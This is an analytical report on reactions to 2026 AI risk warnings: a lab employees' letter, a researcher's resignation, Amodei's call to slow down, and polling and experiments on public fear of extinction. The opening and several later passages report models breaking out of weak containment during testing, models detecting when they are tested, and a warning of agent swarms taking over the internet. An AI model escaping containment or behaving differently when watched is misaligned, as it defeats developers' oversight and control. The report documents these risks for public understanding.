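Both companies paused some of their evaluations, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Altman said the breach had also forced OpenAI to pause training. According to Nolan, the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model and restricted access to it. It is less clear whether Anthropic paused training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions a temporary halt in training, but Anthropic's July account mentions only a halt to cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also began talks with METR about an independent review of its incidents.

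The incidents are evidence about oversight in the five-step argument for existential risk. They show that capable models can get past weak containment and that their developers may find out late. They are not evidence that superintelligence is coming or that a model has formed its own goals.

### The employees' letter

On July 28 employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

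The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted a neutral way to verify that everyone was slowing down at once. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan.

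Support for the letter was less even across the industry than the number of signatures suggests. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, includes 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic, which had proposed a way to enforce an optional pause the month before, therefore supplied 47% of the names. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Even so, the chief scientists of competing companies rarely ask a government for the means to restrain them.

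OpenAI went further on August 18, announcing a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and noted that neither company was stopping.

On September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki, a far more senior researcher, wrote publicly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, saw a consensus forming even among the industry's leaders.

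### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon announced his resignation on the evening of September 8 in seven posts on X, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* published almost in full. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers toned this down in public.

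He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they must get to superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business starting.

Most of this is testimony about what people in the labs believe. Coxon was well placed to report that, and his colleagues could check his account. The testimony is much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because three years of pretraining research do not show how a superintelligence would behave.

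Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied, "Jacob is correct here", as Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and said the company was not clearly on track to have one. He was worried about recursive self-improvement rather than present models, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

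Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that Wednesday, wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. By September 13, Amodei had said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

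The best-known critics objected that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on, though few of them disputed what he said about his colleagues' beliefs. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing secret about their practices.

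The critics were right about the lack of evidence of wrongdoing. In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would come under pressure to do so, just as AI models were getting harder to monitor because they can detect when they are being tested. The complaint that he offered no remedy is only partly fair. He had written that the July break-ins made American labs more likely to agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he did not say who would impose such a ban or how it would be enforced.

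Critics also suspected a marketing exercise, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The suspicion fits Coxon poorly because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale. Hubinger's reply is easier to suspect because he still worked at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that the investor Azeem Azhar said Anthropic should disclose the risk in its S-1, the prospectus it files with regulators, if it believed the risk was real.

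### Comparable warnings since 2023

The table compares Coxon's resignation with earlier warnings that Lichtenberg identified.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Claim | Reach | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, on leaving Google | General AI may be much closer than he had thought; he has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% | Worldwide press coverage; no comparable view count | None tied directly to him, though a senator raised extinction at a hearing that month |
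| May 2024 | Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, on resigning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | None comparable to 2026 |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, on resigning | "The world is in peril", from AI and other crises | About 1 million views in 48 hours | None comparable to September 2026 |
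| July 2026 | More than 1,100 lab employees, including chief executives and chief scientists | The world lacks the tools to slow automated AI development | 1,134 signatures on the first day; no comparable view count | None comparable to September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with three years in the industry, on resigning | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million views within days | Senators of both parties responded within about 48 hours |

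View counts are a weak measure of how much a warning mattered. A view does not necessarily mean that someone read the post, and X's software shows some posts more widely than others. The counts in the table also cover different periods, and X's audience may have changed since 2024. Hinton's warning appeared in The New York Times, so it has no equivalent figure.

Some of the differences are too large for these problems to explain. Forlini put Coxon's views above 150 million less than two days after he posted, at least 100 times what Sharma received in 48 hours. Reach did not depend on seniority, since the most junior person in the table had by far the most views. Coxon's wording was blunter than Leike's or Sharma's, but Hinton had spoken of catastrophe just as bluntly.

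The table cannot show why people listened to Coxon. By September, the break-ins, the opposition to data centers and Hubinger's reply had coincided, and five cases are too few to separate their effects. The list also covers only warnings that a journalist remembered, and it omits Pachocki's. The last column could mislead readers about the bill to ban superintelligence. According to Hajdari's *'A gamble with our lives'*, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on September 3, so Coxon cannot have inspired it.

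### Amodei's call to slow down

Benton resigned from Anthropic too, and explained his decision in an essay on September 11. He wrote that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable" and that humanity "may not survive this transition". He said many safety researchers felt trapped, because they might take part in enormous harm if they continued but would be replaced by less conscientious people if they stopped.

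The next day Amodei published an essay that went further than the July letter he had signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he expected progress to still seem fast. He had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He warned that without a slowdown, AI could be capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

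ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) described his plan, which had three parts:

- Frontier labs would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic would do this without waiting for its competitors, and would provide desks, badges and laptops.
- The US government would, if necessary, grant waivers from antitrust law so that American companies could agree on safety standards.
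- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere did not speed up while American companies slowed down.

Altman quickly committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The evaluators were the easiest part of the plan to accept, because a company can admit them without slowing down. The other two parts, which would let companies slow down together, needed governments to act.

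That gap was the basis of a common objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. paddo summarized the essay as "a plan to keep building". Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a company that believed in it should keep building AI.

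### Whether attention lasted into November

Attention to Coxon's own posts faded within a week. Their total views rose from over 150 million on the afternoon of September 10 to 169 million on September 13, by paddo's figure. That is at most about 6 million views a day, compared with more than 75 million a day at first. Most viral posts probably follow a similar curve, and the slowdown does not mean people had stopped thinking about the warning.

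The argument was still going in early December among people who build AI or write about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Hubinger's 10% is easy to misread as a fixed chance of this kind.

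By then the proposals were more specific than anything in the July letter. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long reply to Dario Amodei's essay published on December 2, discussed risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was frustrated that Amodei still opened his essay by asserting, with little argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

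This is good evidence that people in the industry kept paying attention, but weak evidence about everyone else. A company executive and a specialist blogger would probably have kept writing about extinction even if the rest of the country had lost interest, as others in their positions did in 2024 and 2025.

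## Surveys of fear about extinction, jobs and a bubble

By mid-September 2026, well over half of Americans told pollsters that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Many had been worried for years. But that spring, few voters counted AI among their most important issues, even among those who thought extinction was likely.

Surveys can show that opinion has changed only if they repeat the same question. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that comparable long-run figures on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single moment.

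### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov, whose respondents volunteer for an online panel, has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In 2023, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. By early December 2024 the total was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% at the end of June.

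Fear of extinction fell after the warning left the headlines, but most of that drop had reversed more than a year before Coxon resigned. Fear was rising at about the time members of the House committee on China began asking about loss of control. The June survey had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two such surveys is nearly 6 points. The ten-point fall is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the six-point rise is borderline. The rise is more believable because the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society also grew, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

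YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. These two readings don't show when liberals became more worried, or whether Coxon and the July break-ins had much to do with it. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal between the two polls.

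Pew's best-known question shows a flatter trend. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 people on June 22–28, 2026, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. That share was the same in 2023 and stayed within two points of 52% in between. Concern has risen since 2021, but almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023.

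The total held steady, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Other age groups changed little. Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and terrified in 2026 could have given the same answer both times.

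Gallup, like YouGov, found that worry about AI fell and then rose again. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share saying that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. By Gallup's measure, Americans have become more worried about AI since 2025. But Gallup and Pew both show almost no change since 2023, although liberals became much more worried about extinction.

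### Expected job losses

Predictions of job loss have risen more consistently. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults about job losses by calling randomly chosen telephone numbers (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Economist and YouGov asked a similar question online in September 2025 and February 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The table compares their results with those of Pew and Gallup.

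| Source | Prediction | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, for Pew | Fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | Fewer US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| YouGov, for The Economist | Fewer US jobs | 64% (September 2025) | 63% (February 2026) |

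The Economist/YouGov result could be consistent with the others. Its two surveys were only five months apart, and the later one ended on February 16, when Shumer's essay was new and Citrini had not yet published its scenario. Quinnipiac's figures start earlier and end later, so most of the 14-point rise could have come before September 2025 or in the few weeks after mid-February. Gallup's one-year increase is partly a recovery, because its figure had earlier dipped from 75% to 73%.

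Young adults account for much of the change. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Pew found that the figure for adults under 30 rose from 61% to 73% in two years, bringing them level with middle-aged people.

Workers are much less pessimistic about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor who worked on the survey, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher labor market than to picture themselves losing out in it. In earlier YouGov polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35% between July 2023 and June 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell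 from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

Answers also depend on whose job the survey asks about. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June. A parent with a secure job can worry about a child who is about to graduate, so more people will express fear when asked about their household than when asked only about themselves. The household question may also better predict how people vote, because voters care about their families' prospects as well as their own.

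Many people fear both job loss and extinction. Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults for Reuters on August 13–18, 2025, days after Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong. According to Quartz, 71% feared that too many people would lose their jobs, and 58% said that AI could put the future of humanity at risk. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The overlap was probably larger, since it would be 29% only if everyone who rejected one statement accepted the other.

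### The bubble

There is less survey evidence on fear of a bubble. In the February 2026 Economist/YouGov survey, 54% of Americans said companies were investing too much in AI, 22% said the right amount and 4% too little. A single survey can't show a trend, and this question measures fear of a crash only indirectly. Respondents might say "too much" because they think share prices are inflated, but also because they dislike chatbots or don't want a data center nearby.

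In September 2025, YouGov found that 44% of respondents expected AI's overall effect on the economy to be negative and 13% expected it to be positive. The figures had hardly changed by February 2026, at 45% and 16%, although American searches for "AI bubble" had peaked between the two surveys and software companies' shares had fallen sharply just before the second. Most people may have paid little attention to talk of a bubble, or they may already have been gloomy about AI's economic effects.

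### Data centers and the summer of 2026

The best evidence on the months before September comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, Annenberg could calculate how much each of their answers had changed. When a pollster draws a new sample for each survey, some of the apparent change comes from reaching different people.

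Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in four months. Among people who answered both times, the average increase was 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opposition grew by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and by 15 points among Republicans, to 54%.

Views of AI itself barely changed. The share expecting it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65.4% to 67.9%. Both changes could be due to chance. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) concluded that opinion had shifted mainly on having a data center built near one's home.

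Between the two rounds of interviews, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and proposed a way to enforce a pause in AI development. Neither event turned the public as a whole against AI. The last interviews took place on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed its break-in, so Annenberg's results don't reflect public reaction to it.

In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% of adults opposed a data center in their community and 24% favored one. Among opponents, 72% said electricity costs were part of the reason, 64% named water use and 41% named noise. Quinnipiac read out only those three reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many opponents worried mainly about jobs or superintelligence.

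In Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro had moved to restrict construction, opposition to a local AI data center rose from 68% of voters in February to 74% in July. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24% of voters approved of Shapiro's handling of the issue, 34% disapproved and 42% had no opinion. Many voters were evidently not following his actions on data centers closely, despite the strong opposition to them.

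People also worried about AI for reasons other than jobs, extinction or a crash. In the summer round of the Annenberg survey, more people expected AI to harm privacy and data security (69%) and children's safety online (61%) than to harm employment (58%). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who said they were angry about it had grown from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. This increase came before Coxon's posts.

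### Polls taken after Coxon resigned

Coxon posted on the evening of September 8. Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% said negative in a survey of 1,277 adults ending on September 20, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far. The September survey had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August one was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the increase may be real but is too small to be sure of.

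Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, also repeated a question from March. It found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. So neither pollster found a large shift in general opinion. But both questions concern AI as people experience it now, and someone could become much more afraid of superintelligence without thinking any worse of the chatbot on their phone.

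Other pollsters asked about the danger directly. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) followed within days.

| Poll | Date | Main finding on the danger |
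|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Interviews September 13–15 | 17% think it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity; 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
| Economist/YouGov | Interviews September 18–21 | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious |
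| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | 38% are very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

These results show that fear of extinction was widespread in September, but they are weak evidence that Coxon caused it, because none of the questions in the table has a matching result from August.

Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Coxon and Hubinger warned about AI that escapes human control, but most of the public was more worried about misuse. Since respondents had to choose, the 52% may include many who were also worried about autonomous agents. Still, a politician who talks about terrorists using AI to make weapons is closer to what most voters fear than one who talks about recursive self-improvement.

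The warnings had reached people outside the industry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the audience for a dispute among specialists.

About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were sincere when they said the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two findings are compatible, because a voter can believe that Amodei is afraid of what Anthropic is building and also conclude that Anthropic shouldn't be building it.

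### The partisan gap

In August 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (75% and 78%), according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

Democrats were already more worried about technology than Republicans by the spring of 2026. In a March YouGov survey on technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In a Quinnipiac survey the same month, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The split between liberals and conservatives that YouGov reported in September therefore did not begin with Coxon.

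The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. It was 24 points when the Economist/YouGov poll asked whether AI's risks were very serious, but 10 points in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Republicans are less likely to be alarmed about AI in general, but Landymore (2026) noted in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the 17% who were almost certain of the risk came equally from both groups of voters.

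YouGov's figures also suggest that the gap opened because liberals became more afraid. Conservatives' concern was about the same in 2023 and 2026, even though the president they mostly support had dismissed the warnings. So a Republican senator who warns about extinction has a large potential audience in the party. Commentators disagree about why liberals' fear grew, and the polls don't show which explanation is right.

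Democrats and Republicans differ more on what to do about AI. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause in development and 28% wanted it to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. In Annenberg's summer interviews, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A majority of Republicans thus favored more regulation, while most Republicans in Congress whom NOTUS classified were positive about AI.

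An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from February 27 to March 3, found that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). Voters did not trust either party to handle the issue adequately. Pew has found that 51% of Americans agree with neither party on AI. These people may be open to persuasion by whichever party takes up the subject first, though they may simply not know what either party proposes.

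### Wording, agreement and sponsors

Differences in wording could explain most of the apparent rise in fear of extinction across three 2026 polls. In late May and early June, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In mid-September, 63% of adults told Politico's pollster that there was at least a moderate risk. By the end of the month, Quinnipiac had found that 73% were concerned.

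Hubinger's own view shows why, because he could count as worried in two of the polls and unworried in the third without changing his opinion. He puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose his exact figure is 15%. He would presumably tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned, and he would probably tell Politico's pollster that the risk was moderate or significant. But if "likely" means more than 50%, he would have to tell The Argument that extinction was not likely, unless he expected the danger to grow a great deal after the first ten years.

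The word "concerned" is ambiguous in another way. Some people say how much they worry about the event, given how probable they think it is. Others say how bad it would be, and almost everyone thinks human extinction would be very bad. A pollster can't tell these answers apart without asking separately about probability.

Support for a pause depended partly on the options a poll offered. When Politico offered two choices, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, and 31% said that it should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including slowing down, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

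Slowing AI development is popular however pollsters ask about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. When Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said to stay ahead of other countries. The word "safely" probably raised support for the first option, since few people object to it. Fewer people would probably choose that option if the question specified how far ahead China might get, and more would if it mentioned extinction.

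In the advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% of respondents said yes when asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gave biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Its yes-or-no format invited agreement bias, or acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The examples are also frightening, and the word "could" covers even a remote possibility. A fairer question would offer two opposing statements and ask which is closer to the respondent's view.

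The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement against superintelligence, asked Americans a conditional question. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Someone who is confident that companies will use proper safeguards could also agree, so the result is evidence that people want safeguards, but not that half the country expects disaster.

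Polls sponsored by advocates can be accurate. The AI Policy Institute, which wants AI legislation, reported in *New Polling* (2026) that 55% of voters in contested Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Pew, which does not campaign for such legislation, found 52% and 9% among all adults that summer. The wordings and populations differ, but the advocates' poll did not show an unusually fearful public. An advocate's sponsorship is a reason to read the question carefully, but if the question is fair, the result deserves as much weight as any other pollster's.

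In 2023 YouGov worried that its first poll on extinction had biased people by asking beforehand about a proposed pause and mentioning fears of profound risks. It ran a second poll without that material and added the option to answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Only 10% chose that option, and the share who were concerned was almost identical to the first poll's. Of nine possible causes of human extinction in the second poll, AI ranked fifth by the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned about it.

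### How voters rank AI

Poll respondents can say they are very concerned about one issue without giving up any other concern, and nobody checks whether they act on it. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% to 55%. This suggests that many people's worries about AI have little effect on their daily behavior. It doesn't prove that the worries were insincere, since giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent extinction.

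Opinions that people can express without consequence can also be unstable. Annenberg asked the same people in spring and summer about AI's expected effect on the country, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the answers lined up perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Many people had therefore changed their answers, even though the national total had hardly moved. Some had presumably reconsidered, and others may never have had a settled opinion.

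When people rank issues, choosing AI means leaving out something else. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters about both extinction and their priorities between May 29 and June 3, 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

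The rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, then 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly. Since 6% ranked AI highly, the other 4% did not think extinction likely or were unsure.

| Percentage of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
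| Do not think so, or unsure | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7.4% of people who thought AI would probably kill everyone (2 in 27) ranked it as a leading issue, compared with 5.5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Expecting extinction seems to have made voters barely more likely to prioritize AI.

Even that small difference may not exist, because the published percentages are rounded. A reported 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and 25% could be 24.5% to 25.5%, so the share of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If it was 1%, fewer than 4% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, which would make them less likely to do so than other voters. If it was 3%, about 11% did, which would make them more than twice as likely. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. Even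 allowing for rounding, roughly nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely considered at least two other issues more important.

This need not be irrational. Voters tend to name problems they think politicians can solve, and someone who considers extinction inevitable has no reason to vote on it. Others may have had a distant date in mind, since The Argument's question about extinction was not about the next few years. Some may have answered yes without thinking about it before.

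The table also shows that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, though the figures are rounded and the true share could be as low as about half. These voters may have been worried about jobs, data centers or their children's schooling, or seen AI as an opportunity. So a rise in the share of voters naming AI as a top issue would not by itself show that the extinction warning had become more important to voters.

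The Argument conducted its poll before the July break-ins and Coxon's resignation, and the headline results of the September polls measure concern rather than priorities. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thought that an issue's salience could change fast once a theoretical danger became real, as it had with abortion. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 wasn't clear until the Supreme Court did it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis for AI to matter as much to voters. The July break-ins were real but had almost no effect on the public, whereas the abortion ruling changed what was legal in many states within weeks. By Jain's reasoning, a wave of layoffs that voters could see would do more than another warning to make AI a leading issue. The November exit poll offered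 a first test of how far it had become one.

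## Experiments on how warnings about AI change opinion

Experiments provide little evidence that fear of extinction makes people less worried about AI's present harms. They show much less clearly which warning makes people want to act.

Polls can't settle either question. Suppose 60% of people who read Coxon's post are very worried about AI, compared with 40% of those who didn't. The post may have frightened its readers, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it. Randomly assigning people to read the post or not rules out the second explanation, because it makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and existing worries.

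### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

Critics of the extinction warning say it distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants.

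Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening lines on a single topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

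The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
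| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower.

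That fall is the best evidence for distraction, but how seriously to take it depends on the adjustment for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 27 hypotheses for Study 2. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 1.35 false discoveries (27 × 0.05). The fall was easily significant before the adjustment but just missed the threshold after it.

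Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Hoes and Gilardi's "no distraction" finding therefore means that they found no consistent reduction in concern, which does not prove that the effect is zero. Study 3's estimated effect of 0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Study 2's estimate is well outside that interval. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each rated one randomly chosen harm of each type instead of all of them, but nobody has shown that either difference matters.

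The estimates for immediate harm combine job loss with problems such as bias and misinformation, so they don't show whether worry about jobs in particular rose or fell. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the worries, but based their conclusion on separate ratings of each worry, which can all rise together.

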